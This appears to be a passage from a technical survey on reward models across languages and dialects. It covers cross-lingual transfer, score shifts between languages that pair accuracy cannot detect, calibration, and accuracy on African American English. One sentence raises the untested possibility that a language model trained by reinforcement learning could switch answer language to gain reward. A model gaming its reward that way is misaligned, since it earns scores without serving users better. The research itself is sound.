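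The effect of English training also varies widely by category, which the averages don't show. On Chinese reasoning pairs, English training raised accuracy by 26.7 points with Llama 3B and 16.9 points with Qwen 3B. On Chinese chat, it lowered accuracy by 14.0 points with Llama and 11.1 with Qwen, leaving the English-trained Llama model at 54.7%, close to chance. When reasoning is excluded, the Chinese-trained 3B models score 2 to 3 points higher in Chinese than the English-trained ones, while English training still gives higher accuracy in the other three languages, though by a smaller margin in most cases.

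The loss on Chinese chat does not seem to come from a lack of Chinese training pairs. Models trained on Spanish, Italian or Korean pairs also beat the English-trained models on it, in most cases by 10 points or more. These models were all trained on machine-translated text, and the test pairs were also machine-translated, so familiarity with such text may have helped. Hong and colleagues did not test this.

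The Chinese-trained Llama model was right on 52.6% of reasoning pairs in Chinese but on 86.6% of the English originals. It had evidently learned something useful about judging reasoning, yet it did worst in the language it was trained on. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' suggestion that reward models learn patterns that cause errors in their own training language. Poor translation of the mathematics and code could also explain the low Chinese score.

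### What happens to the model's internal representations

Hong and colleagues propose that English works well because training on it disturbs the original language model least. A classifier reward model calculates its score from the hidden state, which is a list of numbers. They argue that if preference training damages the information about different languages in these numbers, the reward model will judge those languages less accurately.

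To measure the disturbance, they took passages from Belebele, which has the same texts in many languages, and recorded the hidden state for each passage in all five languages. Stacking the five lists gives a matrix with five singular values, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_5$, which describe how far the lists spread out in separate directions. They then calculated the share of the largest one:

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\sigma_3+\sigma_4+\sigma_5}.$$

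If the five lists are identical, $f$ is 1. For lists of equal magnitude, $f$ is 0.2 if they point in unrelated directions and about 0.63 if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9. A rise in $f$ during training therefore means that the model represents the five languages more similarly.

English-trained reward models stayed closest to the original language model on this measure, and Korean-trained ones moved furthest towards 1. The shift was larger in Llama than in Qwen, and Llama also lost more accuracy when trained on the target language instead of English (an average of 4.8 points, compared with 3.2 for Qwen). Korean training gave the lowest average accuracy across the four languages with Qwen 3B and the second lowest with Llama.

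The argument also requires that the original representations are worth keeping. To test this, Hong and colleagues compared the sizes of token embeddings, which are the numbers a model first uses to encode each word or piece of a word. In Llama and Qwen, the sizes are similar for English and the other languages. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which learned almost entirely from English, the sizes differ, most clearly for Korean and Chinese. This is indirect evidence that Llama and Qwen learned the other languages reasonably well.

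This evidence is correlational and comes from two language models. A direct test would be to limit how much the representations change during training on Korean pairs and check whether accuracy recovers. A higher $f$ also may not be harmful in itself, because a reward model that represented a good answer the same way in every language could transfer very well. $f$ does not measure whether good and bad responses remain distinguishable.

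The experiment can't separate the effect of language from the effect of translation either. The English pairs were the originals, and the other versions were machine translations that may have contained errors or unnatural wording. More than half of the pairs Hong and colleagues collected also had labels from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that judged the English text. A fairer comparison would include preference pairs that people wrote and labelled in Korean, along with English translations.

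The language models' earlier training may also matter. Only about 8% of the text used to train the Llama 3 series was multilingual. Preference training in English may disturb such a model the least simply because English is its strongest language. The result could differ for a model trained mainly on Korean or Chinese.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, found the opposite ranking in a similar comparison, so English pairs are not always better than translated ones, even for small models. They trained reward models from Gemma-2b, a small model, on questions and answers from three Reddit forums, either in the original English or translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. In those three languages, the models trained on translations averaged 65.9% accuracy, and the models trained on English averaged 62.0%.

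### Why English still scores higher

A reward model trained on English pairs can be much less accurate in Chinese than in English, even when English pairs are the best training data available for Chinese. Hong and colleagues' English-trained Llama model was right on 90.0% of pairs in English, 79.3% in Spanish and 70.2% in Chinese. Training on translated Chinese pairs lowered the Chinese figure to 65.6%.

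Training reward models on translated pairs did not remove the accuracy gap between English and other languages. All twelve models that Hong and colleagues trained this way scored 6 to 15 points higher in English than in their training language. The Chinese-trained Llama model, for instance, reached 81.0% in English. Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than the language of the training pairs, such as the language model's weaker knowledge of other languages or flaws in the translated test.

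The translated test probably accounts for some of the drop in accuracy outside English. On Hong and colleagues' version of RewardBench, GPT-4o fell from 86.7% in English to 80.4% in Spanish and 72.1% in Chinese. On M-RewardBench, its average drop was at most about 4 points, so Hong and colleagues' test probably exaggerates how badly other models handle Chinese.

### Scoring with English prompts or translated responses

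Researchers can apply a reward model trained in English to other languages by translating every response into English before scoring it, or by translating only the prompt. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared both methods in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, using an implicit reward model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on English preferences.

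In the usual formula for an implicit reward model, Yang and colleagues left the response in its own language but replaced the prompt with its English version, preceded by an instruction to answer in the response's language. They also subtracted a penalty for length. For $x_{\text{en}}$, the English prompt with that instruction, the score is

$$r = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha |y|,$$

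where $|y|$ is the length of the response and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

The accuracy figures come from 100 pairs per language, with GPT-4o's choices as the labels. The published averages include English, but the last column below leaves English out because the three implicit methods are identical in that language.

| Scoring method | English | Average of Spanish, Russian, German and French |
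|---|---|---|
| Implicit, English prompt and original response | 71% | 65% |
| Implicit, original prompt and response | 71% | 56% |
| Implicit, English prompt and translated response | 71% | 47% |
| Classifier trained on multilingual human preferences | 65% | 62% |

Scoring against an English prompt was 9 points more accurate than scoring against the original prompt. With 400 pairs, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the English-prompt method's 3-point lead over the classifier could easily be. The test pairs also came from responses that the English-prompt method had ranked highest and lowest, which may favour it.

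Scoring translated responses was no more accurate than guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest that translation distorted them. Implicit reward models may be especially sensitive to such distortion, since Razin and colleagues found them less robust to translation than classifiers. A classifier with a better translator might therefore give a different result.

### Training on unlabelled text

Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, trains a reward model on English preference pairs and unlabelled text in the target language. The model has two outputs. One learns to score responses from the English pairs. The other, called the critic, learns to tell English hidden states from those of the target language. The underlying language model learns to produce hidden states that the critic can't easily tell apart.

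The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the target language, $\epsilon_T$, is at most

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2} W_1,$$

where $\epsilon_S$ is the error in English and $K$ limits how quickly the score can change as the text changes. Error here means the average probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the wrong response. Training tries to reduce both terms on the right.

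On the Reddit data, DIAL raised average accuracy in Korean, Thai and Chinese from 62.1% to 66.1%. Training on labelled translations gave about the same accuracy (65.9%), but training on labelled English and translated pairs together reached 67.9%. The gains from DIAL were mostly larger in Korean and Thai than in Chinese.

DIAL improves accuracy by making the model's representations of different languages more similar, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such convergence harms Korean-trained reward models. The effect may depend on which responses end up close together. In Wu and Choudhury's plots, DIAL brought good English responses close to good Korean ones and kept both apart from bad responses. They warn that the method could also match good responses in one language with bad ones in the other, since the unlabelled text doesn't show which responses are better.

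### Multilingual judges

Generative reward models can learn from judgements explained in many languages. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained judge models of three sizes on English examples and on new ones in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new prompts, responses and judgements directly in those languages. The training data also included ratings of translations.

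They tested each ingredient separately by adding it to the same English data and training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. Besides accuracy, they measured how useful each judge was for best-of-N sampling. A small language model wrote 30 answers to each request in French, Chinese and Hindi, and the judge chose one. The last column shows how often the chosen answer would beat the small model's ordinary answer, according to a larger language model.

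| Data added to English | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Best-of-30 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 78.2% | 61.4% |
| Translated examples, three languages | 62.8% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Directly written examples, three languages | 64.8% | 76.9% | 68.7% |
| Directly written examples, five languages | 66.2% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Ratings of translations | 67.5% | 78.0% | 59.7% |

Adding translated examples to the English data lowered accuracy on MM-Eval and made no difference on M-RewardBench. Directly written examples did better on MM-Eval but slightly worse on the translated pairs of M-RewardBench. The choice of language model mattered more than any of these additions. With English data alone, starting from Qwen instead of Mistral raised accuracy by 10 points on MM-Eval and almost 14 on M-RewardBench.

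Anugraha and colleagues trained their mR3 judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. They started with more than 3 million examples and had GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, write out its reasoning for each. They kept an example only if GPT-OSS-120B judged it correctly under three conditions: with instructions and reasoning in English, with only the instructions in the target language, and with both in the target language. They also removed examples that a smaller model judged correctly every time. The final training set ran from easy examples to hard ones.

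This training improved M-RewardBench accuracy by 3.1 points for the 4B version of Qwen3, 1.9 for the 8B version and 0.7 for the 14B version, evidently because larger models had less to learn from it. Judges that Anugraha and colleagues had earlier trained only on English examples mostly did not become more accurate in other languages. The 8B judge was 0.7 points less accurate than untrained Qwen3 on M-RewardBench and 1.9 points less accurate on MM-Eval. However, these judges had at most 14,000 training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language.

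The mR3 judges were most accurate when they reasoned in English, even about responses in other languages. Training improved accuracy most when the judges reasoned in the target language, and they then outperformed untrained models reasoning in English. Native speakers of 12 languages rated the factual quality of the trained judges' target-language reasoning at 2.78 out of 3, compared with 2.06 for untrained Qwen3.

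### Languages with very little data

Transfer from English can fail almost completely in low-resource languages. Ghosal and colleagues tested two classifiers on three English preference datasets translated into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. Average accuracy across the 24 combinations of classifier, dataset and language was 52.7%, barely better than guessing.

Placing randomly chosen examples before the text to be scored seldom helped. RELIC therefore trains a search model to find examples that raise the scores of good responses and lower those of bad ones. With RELIC, average accuracy rose to 65.0%.

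RELIC needs some single responses marked as good or bad, but no preference pairs in the target language. Because RELIC picks examples separately for each response, the search model may itself be learning to recognise good responses, which could explain part of the gain. The method is also untested outside Indian languages.

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes training a model first on languages with plenty of preference data, so that it can adapt to a new language from few examples. Some data in the new language may still be needed. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with nine language models, found that English was often not the best language to transfer from. For Swahili and Telugu, training in the language itself helped more, and transfer from other languages worked less well. That study trained language models, not reward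 models, so it is only indirect evidence about how reward models transfer.

### Whether higher accuracy gives better responses

Some experiments suggest that a more accurate reward model produces a better language model. Yang and colleagues used each of their three implicit scoring methods to label new preference pairs, then trained the language model on those pairs. Win rates followed the same order as accuracy. Scoring against English prompts raised win rates by 3 to 6 points in every language after one round. Scoring against the original prompts raised them by about 4 points in French but hardly at all in German, and translating the responses lowered them in every language except English. GPT-4o supplied the accuracy labels and GPT-4 judged the trained models, so preferences shared by the two may make accuracy and win rate agree more closely.

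After two rounds of training with English prompts, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai. Swahili had the lowest starting win rate and the smallest gain, rising from 3.4% to 6.3%.

Hong and colleagues used their English-trained and target-trained reward models to label responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained that model on the labeled responses. The English-trained reward models produced better language models in Spanish, Italian and Korean, where they were also more accurate. In Chinese, both kinds of reward model produced equally good language models, although the English-trained ones were more accurate on average. The test used open-ended requests, so the English-trained reward models' weakness on Chinese chat may have cancelled out their advantage in reasoning.

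Other results show little connection between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting outputs. Wu and colleagues ranked source languages by reward model accuracy and by the quality of the resulting summaries, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Some of their dialogue reward models were less accurate than a simple rule based on response length, yet still improved the responses.

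Pombal and colleagues found an even sharper difference. Untrained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was right on 80.8% of M-RewardBench pairs, but the answers it chose from 30 beat the ordinary answers only 54.6% of the time. Hercule 7B, a judge trained on translated examples, was right on 65.1% of pairs, and its chosen answers won 64.9% of the time. This may be partly because each judge had to rate the 30 answers one at a time, with ties broken at random. A judge that compares two responses well but gives many answers the same rating would be bad at choosing the best of 30.

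Anugraha and colleagues compared two reward models, mR3-Qwen3-14B and Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, by using each to label training pairs for the same language model. The two reward models score about the same on M-RewardBench, but mR3 scores much higher on MM-Eval. The language model trained with mR3 did better on mathematics and on questions about regional knowledge (68.8% compared with 66.1% on the regional questions). On open-ended requests in 23 languages, the one trained with Nemotron won more often (47.0% of the time compared with 45.2%). Both trained models did better on these requests than the original model, which won 39.1% of the time.

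## Score differences between languages that accuracy cannot detect

A reward model can rank the better response first in every language and still give higher scores in some languages than in others. Pair accuracy can't detect this, because it compares only the two responses in a pair, which are normally in the same language.

### Why accuracy stays the same

Suppose every score $r$ in one language changes to $g(r)$, where $g$ is a strictly increasing function, meaning that the higher of two scores always stays higher. Then

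$$g\big(r(x,y^{+})\big) > g\big(r(x,y^{-})\big) \iff r(x,y^{+}) > r(x,y^{-}),$$

and tied scores stay tied. Every pair counts exactly as before, so accuracy does not change. Adding a constant $c$ is the special case $g(r) = r + c$.

A reward model can be 90% accurate in both English and Hindi whether its Hindi scores are ten points higher than its English scores for the same content, ten points lower, or spread over a range twice as wide.

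Training does not remove a constant shift either, because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair. Ordinary preference pairs therefore give the model no information about how a Hindi score should compare with an English one.

### The same responses scored in 23 languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues used RewardBench and M-RewardBench to test whether four classifiers and four LLM judges score the same content differently across languages. The test covered 23 languages, including English, with 100 responses per language in each of the four categories. The models scored only the rejected response from each pair, because chosen responses tend to score near the top of the scale, which hides differences. The judges gave ratings from 1 to 5, following instructions translated into the language of the response. The classifiers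 received only the prompt and the response.

Average scores differed significantly between languages for all eight models. The judges' average rating ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25. The classifiers use different scales, so the researchers standardised each model's scores before averaging them. The resulting average was lowest for English, at −0.54, and highest for Greek, at 0.54.

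Languages with less available text mostly received higher scores. The researchers measured available text by each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The Spearman correlation between this share and the classifiers' average scores was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings are exactly reversed. The association was weaker for the judges.

The pattern has exceptions. The study classes Indonesian as one of six mid-resource languages, but the classifiers scored it level with Chinese, and only English scored lower. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave its highest reasoning scores to English. The models agreed more on which languages scored highest and lowest than on the full ranking.

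Some of the shift may come from translation. Gureja and colleagues translated M-RewardBench from English by machine, although Zhou, Resck and colleagues describe the translation as professional. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that LLM judges are biased towards machine-translated wording, and this bias could raise scores in the other languages. For the judges, the translated instructions could also have contributed.

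### Acceptance rates under one threshold

Systems that filter responses by score often apply one threshold to all languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues set a threshold at the median score for each model and category, so that about half of all responses passed, and compared the share accepted in each language. For the classifiers, the largest gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 43 percentage points, on Chat-Hard. This figure seems to be an average over the four classifiers, because one of them had a 44-point gap between English and Ukrainian on Safety.

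That model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The last row of the table is a calculation from the first two, assuming that they describe the same pairs.

| Safety category | English | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 93% | 87% |
| Rejected responses that passed the threshold | 23% | 67% |
| Correctly ranked pairs whose rejected response passed | at most 23% | at least 54% |

Ranking errors cannot explain the high acceptance rate in Ukrainian. The model accepted the rejected response in 67% of Ukrainian pairs but misranked only 13%, so in at least 54% of pairs it scored the chosen response higher and still accepted the rejected one.

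In one prompt in this category, the user asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The chosen response challenges the premise and the rejected one accepts it. The model ranked them correctly in both languages, but the rejected response scored −4.51 in English, which fell below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian translation, which passed. Some rejected responses in the category are needless refusals rather than harmful answers. A real filter might also use a stricter threshold than the median, which would change the size of the gap.

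The effect on acceptance rates depends on how large the shift is relative to the spread of scores. If scores in language $\ell$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share above a threshold $T$ is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu_\ell}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal spreads, acceptance rates of 23% and 67% imply that the Ukrainian average is about 1.2 standard deviations above the English one.

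Zhou, Resck and colleagues' results are more mixed than their description of accuracy as above 90% and stable across languages. Over Chat and Safety, the classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 83.0% to 90.9%, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B fell to 56% on Hebrew chat. The researchers also counted ties as correct, which favours judges that give whole-number ratings. Still, even where accuracy exceeded 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

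The researchers repeated the test with two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B.

| Judge | Category | Highest minus lowest average rating | Correlation with resource level | Acceptance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Chat-Hard | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Chat-Hard | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 |

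In all four tests, Hindi and Hebrew were among the three highest-rated languages and English was among the three lowest. The study calls both models frontier judges, but both are much weaker than the strongest models now in use, which could behave differently.

### Uncertainty as an explanation

It is surprising that models give higher scores in languages they handle less well. Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that a model applies a lower standard when it is unsure what a good response looks like. To measure uncertainty, they took the language model underlying each classifier and calculated how improbable it found each response:

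$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \ln P(t_j \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}).$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_T$ are the response's tokens (words or pieces of words) and $c$ is the prompt. Languages with a higher average negative log-likelihood (NLL) had higher average scores (Spearman correlation 0.81).

However, this sum also grows with length, and language models split text in less familiar languages into more tokens. For URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, the sum averages 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the average per token is almost the same, at 33.97 and 33.52, so the sums differ almost entirely because of the number of tokens. The researchers argue that dividing by the number of tokens would cancel the uncertainty they want to measure. But given these figures, the correlation could equally come from a preference for responses with more tokens.

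The values per token are also implausibly high. Guessing at random among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 possible tokens would give $\ln 128{,}000 \approx 11.8$, and a working language model should give a much lower value, so the calculation may contain an error.

Measures that do not use token probabilities give better support. Two of the judges, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, evaluated each response five times, and the researchers measured how much the evaluations differed in meaning. Languages whose evaluations differed more received higher ratings, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. Across individual responses, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.24.

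The language of a response still affected its score after controlling for NLL. Predictions of each classifier's scores from NLL and language were significantly better than predictions from NLL alone in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category. On Chat-Hard, adding language raised the explained share of the variation in Skywork-Reward-Llama's scores from 1.4% to 20.5%.

If uncertainty itself raises scores, less probable responses should also score higher within a single language. For URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, they scored higher on Safety in all 23 languages but lower on Chat-Hard in all 23, so uncertainty is at most part of the explanation.

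### The direction of the shift

Other studies find that language affects scores, but they disagree about which languages benefit. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) cites four earlier studies in which LLM judges gave lower ratings in low-resource languages. In its own experiments, seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. A judge that is right more often when the correct answer is in English favours English.

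Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, but M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured the other language. The judge's own language model often assigned a higher probability to the English answers, but this explained only part of the preference.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares scores for translations of a response into ten languages, while keeping the prompt in its original language. Two classifiers tended to score English higher. In both studies, at least one response was in a different language from the prompt, and such a response may deserve a lower score because users usually want an answer in their own language. The 23-language test avoids this problem because each prompt and its responses are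 in the same language.

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) asked four judges to compare English and Chinese answers with the same meaning. The judges called most pairs ties and chose the Chinese answer more often in the rest. On ordinary pairs, they were most accurate in English and changed 10.7% to 14.4% of their choices when the text was in Chinese or a mix of the two languages.

One newer classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gives similar average scores in different European languages. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott used it to score more than a million responses in each of seven languages. The averages differed by at most about 0.9 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 within each language. Under the normal distribution above, that difference would change the acceptance rate around the median by only about 6 percentage points. But a language model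 wrote the responses separately in each language, so differences in their quality could have hidden a shift in the scores. None of the languages that scored highest in the 23-language test were among the seven.

### When the shift matters

A shift causes errors when a system compares scores from different languages with each other or with one fixed threshold, as in filtering or choosing the best of several responses in different languages. It also affects evaluations of AI models. The judges in the 23-language test would score a model half a point higher in Hindi than in Italian even if it answered equally well in both.

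In reinforcement learning, a language model that can choose which language to answer in could earn more reward by switching to one that the reward model scores higher. Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn of this but do not test it.

The shift cancels when a system compares only responses to one prompt in one language. In best-of-N sampling, the response with the top score stays on top after any strictly increasing change. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to a prompt and converts their scores into

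$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves $A_i$ unchanged, and so does multiplying them by a positive constant. A change that stretches one part of the scale more than another would still affect training.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott built preference pairs by comparing responses within each language. From 64 responses to a prompt, they took the highest-scoring one as chosen and the one closest to two standard deviations below the mean as rejected. Adding a constant to every score in a language would not change which responses they picked. Language models trained on these pairs beat their original versions in 28 of 30 comparisons across 15 languages, although the reward model was trained only on English preference data.

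### Calibrating scores between languages

The simplest correction subtracts each language's average shift. If $\mu_\ell$ is the average score in language $\ell$ and $\mu$ the average over all languages, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - (\mu_\ell - \mu).$$

Zhou, Resck and colleagues applied this to the four classifiers. The table gives the gap in acceptance rates between languages, in percentage points.

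| Category | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

The correction applies a single offset to each language, which makes the average scores equal by definition, but scores can still differ in spread. Their standard deviation was 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian, so the same threshold can accept different shares of responses in the two languages. About 19% of the variation left after the correction came from individual responses scoring differently in particular languages, which a single offset per language cannot fix. The researchers estimated the offsets from the same responses they tested, so the remaining gap would probably be larger on new ones.

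This method needs equivalent content in every language. If the Hindi responses in a sample were really better than the others, subtracting their higher average score would remove a true difference in quality.

Subtracting an offset has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each language. Both depend on identifying the language first, which is unreliable for text that mixes languages.

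Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, propose a correction that compares several judges and needs no human labels. Six judges rated the same software-engineering work in eight languages on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, GPT-4o scored it 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. For judge $b$ in language $\ell$, the method subtracts

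$$(m_{\ell b} - m_b) - (m_\ell - m).$$

The four terms are the judge's average score in that language, the judge's average over all languages, all judges' average in that language, and the average over all judges and languages.

This removes only differences between judges. If every judge rates Hindi five points too high, the first and third terms rise equally and cancel, as do the second and fourth. A tendency shared by all the judges, such as scoring low-resource languages more generously, would therefore remain. Mahmood and colleagues point out that correcting it requires an outside standard such as human ratings.

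They also report that on M-RewardBench the correction raised agreement between five judges' combined choices and the benchmark's labels from 68.7% to 76.6%. Accuracy could change because they subtracted a constant from the difference between the chosen and rejected scores, which can reverse a choice. Subtracting the same constant from both scores would leave that difference, and therefore accuracy, unchanged.

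However, the formula does not explain the gain. The combined choice depended on the average difference over the five judges, and the corrections in each language sum to zero across judges, so they should not change that average. Ties may be responsible, since the study counted them as errors and tiny rounding differences could have broken them.

In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) trained language models on responses to the same prompt in different languages, so they needed scores that were comparable across languages. They scored each response by its similarity to a reference answer, not with a preference-trained reward model, but found a similar problem. Translations with the same meaning received different similarity scores depending on the two languages involved.

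The first correction subtracts the typical score for translations between the two languages being compared, measured relative to an overall average. In one example, a Korean response scored 0.937 and a Chinese one 0.934 against a Korean reference. After correction, the Chinese response scored higher, at 0.926 to 0.905. The second correction replaces each score with its quantile, which is the share of scores in a reference sample for the same two languages that are no higher.

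Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 32.2 on five benchmarks after this training, compared with 30.4 after ordinary GRPO. That gain also includes the benefit of sampling responses in several languages, so it does not measure the effect of calibration alone.

Developers could also correct a reward model's scores by converting them to quantiles within each language. This would make acceptance rates nearly equal across languages at every threshold, even where the spread of scores differs, but it would also accept the same share of responses in a language where the responses were really worse. Offsets and quantiles both preserve the order of scores within a language, so pair accuracy cannot show whether they have worked. Developers can check by comparing acceptance rates for the same content in different languages.

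## Accuracy on African American English and other dialects

Reward models can also be less accurate on a dialect than on the standard variety of the same language. Most of the evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black Americans speak. Researchers also call it African American Language or African American Vernacular English.

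Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 12 classifiers and five implicit reward models on RewardBench pairs they had rewritten into AAE. They left out pairs containing code, which rewriting could break, and kept 1,843 of the 2,985. They asked whether the models pick the better response less often in AAE, whether they score AAE text lower than the same text in mainstream American English, and whether they favour mainstream replies to AAE prompts. The answers can differ because a uniform penalty on AAE responses, like a uniform score shift between languages, would leave accuracy unchanged.

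### How rules turn mainstream English into dialect

Mire and colleagues rewrote the text with software, starting with ten grammar rules from *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The software labels each word's part of speech and role in the sentence, then applies a rule wherever the sentence meets that rule's conditions. To check the rules, Ziems and colleagues had three AAE speakers from Atlanta judge each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. The table shows six of the rules and how often the speakers approved the change.

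| Mainstream English | Rewritten | Majority approved | All three approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are better than before | We better than before | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| She studies linguistics | She study linguistics | 97.1% | 82.3% |
| He doesn't have a camera | He don't have no camera | 95.9% | 73.6% |
| Rolanda's bed | Rolanda bed | 97.9% | 85.3% |
| I had written it | I done wrote it | 95.4% | 72.7% |
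| There is some milk in the fridge | It's some milk in the fridge | 91.4% | 57.9% |

These figures describe single changes, and a long response contains many. If each change independently had a 95% chance of being acceptable, a response with 20 changes would have only a 36% chance that all of them were acceptable. The program also applies the rules wherever it can, while speakers vary in which features they use and how often. Ziems and colleagues warn that the density of dialect features may look exaggerated.

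Mire and colleagues then used a second tool, PhonATe, which respells words to show pronunciation, such as "rememba" for "remember". Linguistics students who speak AAE had rated its versions of social media posts at 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. PhonATe garbled some RewardBench responses, changing the answer to one division problem to "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5."

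A dialect classifier built from tweets gave the chosen responses an average AAE probability of 0.06 before rewriting and 0.10 after. AAE texts written by people scored 0.39. By this measure, the rewriting moved the responses only slightly towards human-written AAE, though the classifier may give formal answers a low score in any dialect.

### The drop in accuracy

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten pairs, by 1 to 7 points and by 4 on average. The drop was significant for 12 of them under McNemar's test, after a correction for testing many models. The most accurate model, InternLM2-20B, fell from 89% to 85%. Classifiers lost 4.0 points on average and implicit models 3.8, so the kind of model made little difference. On M-RewardBench, translation lowered the accuracy of these two kinds of model by more than 8 points on average, about twice as much, though the models and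 items differed.

In one pair, the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The chosen response is a polite refusal and the rejected one is "1234". Matter-0.1-7B, an implicit model, scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but scored "1234" higher after rewriting.

This reversal need not mean that the model misunderstood the question. The rules changed the refusal in many places but had nothing to change in "1234", so the rewritten pair sets a dialect response against one with no dialect in it. Suppose rewriting lowers the chosen response's score by $\delta^{+}$ and the rejected one's by $\delta^{-}$. A correct choice becomes wrong when

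$$\delta^{+} - \delta^{-} > r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-}).$$

A model that scores dialect lower will therefore make new errors whenever the rules change the chosen response much more than the rejected one. In three of the eight reversals that Mire and colleagues print, the rejected response is very short and the rules left it unchanged. They picked these examples as illustrations, so the share among all reversals could be quite different.

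Rewriting only the prompt and leaving both responses in mainstream English would avoid this problem and be closer to what most users see. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, found that OLMo-2-7B, an open model, used AAE features at 57% of their natural rate when asked to write in the user's variety, but at only 1% in its ordinary replies to AAE requests. Mire and colleagues do not report accuracy for pairs with an AAE prompt and two responses in mainstream English.

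Unnatural wording may also have contributed to the drop, but an older experiment suggests it may not be the main cause. Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones in mainstream English. It classified 94.6% of the original sentences correctly and 92.4% of the rewritten ones. On a smaller set of sentences that AAE speakers had approved or reworded, it was right 92.0% of the time, so accuracy was no better on text that speakers found natural. But RoBERTa is not a reward model, and film reviews are much shorter than most RewardBench responses.

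Mire and colleagues suggest that the reward models were trained on too little AAE. The dialect classifier assigned an average AAE probability of only 0.05 to 0.08 to the public datasets used to train these models. Kou and colleagues detected dialect in less than 1% of the prompts in two widely used preference datasets. Neither study tested whether retraining a reward model with more AAE improved its accuracy.

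### Whether the dialect itself scores lower

Mire and colleagues compared scores for the same content in both varieties using Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation. In this table, a positive value means the mainstream version scored higher.

| Texts compared | Range of d | Models favouring mainstream | Models favouring AAE | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
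| RewardBench responses and their rewritten versions | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| AAE texts by people and mainstream versions by people | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Two replies to an AAE prompt | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Two replies to a mainstream prompt | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Every model scored the machine-rewritten responses lower, but the results for AAE that people had written varied across the 17 models, and the average effect was close to zero (−0.07). If reward models simply penalised AAE, most of them should have scored the human-written AAE lower than the mainstream versions too.

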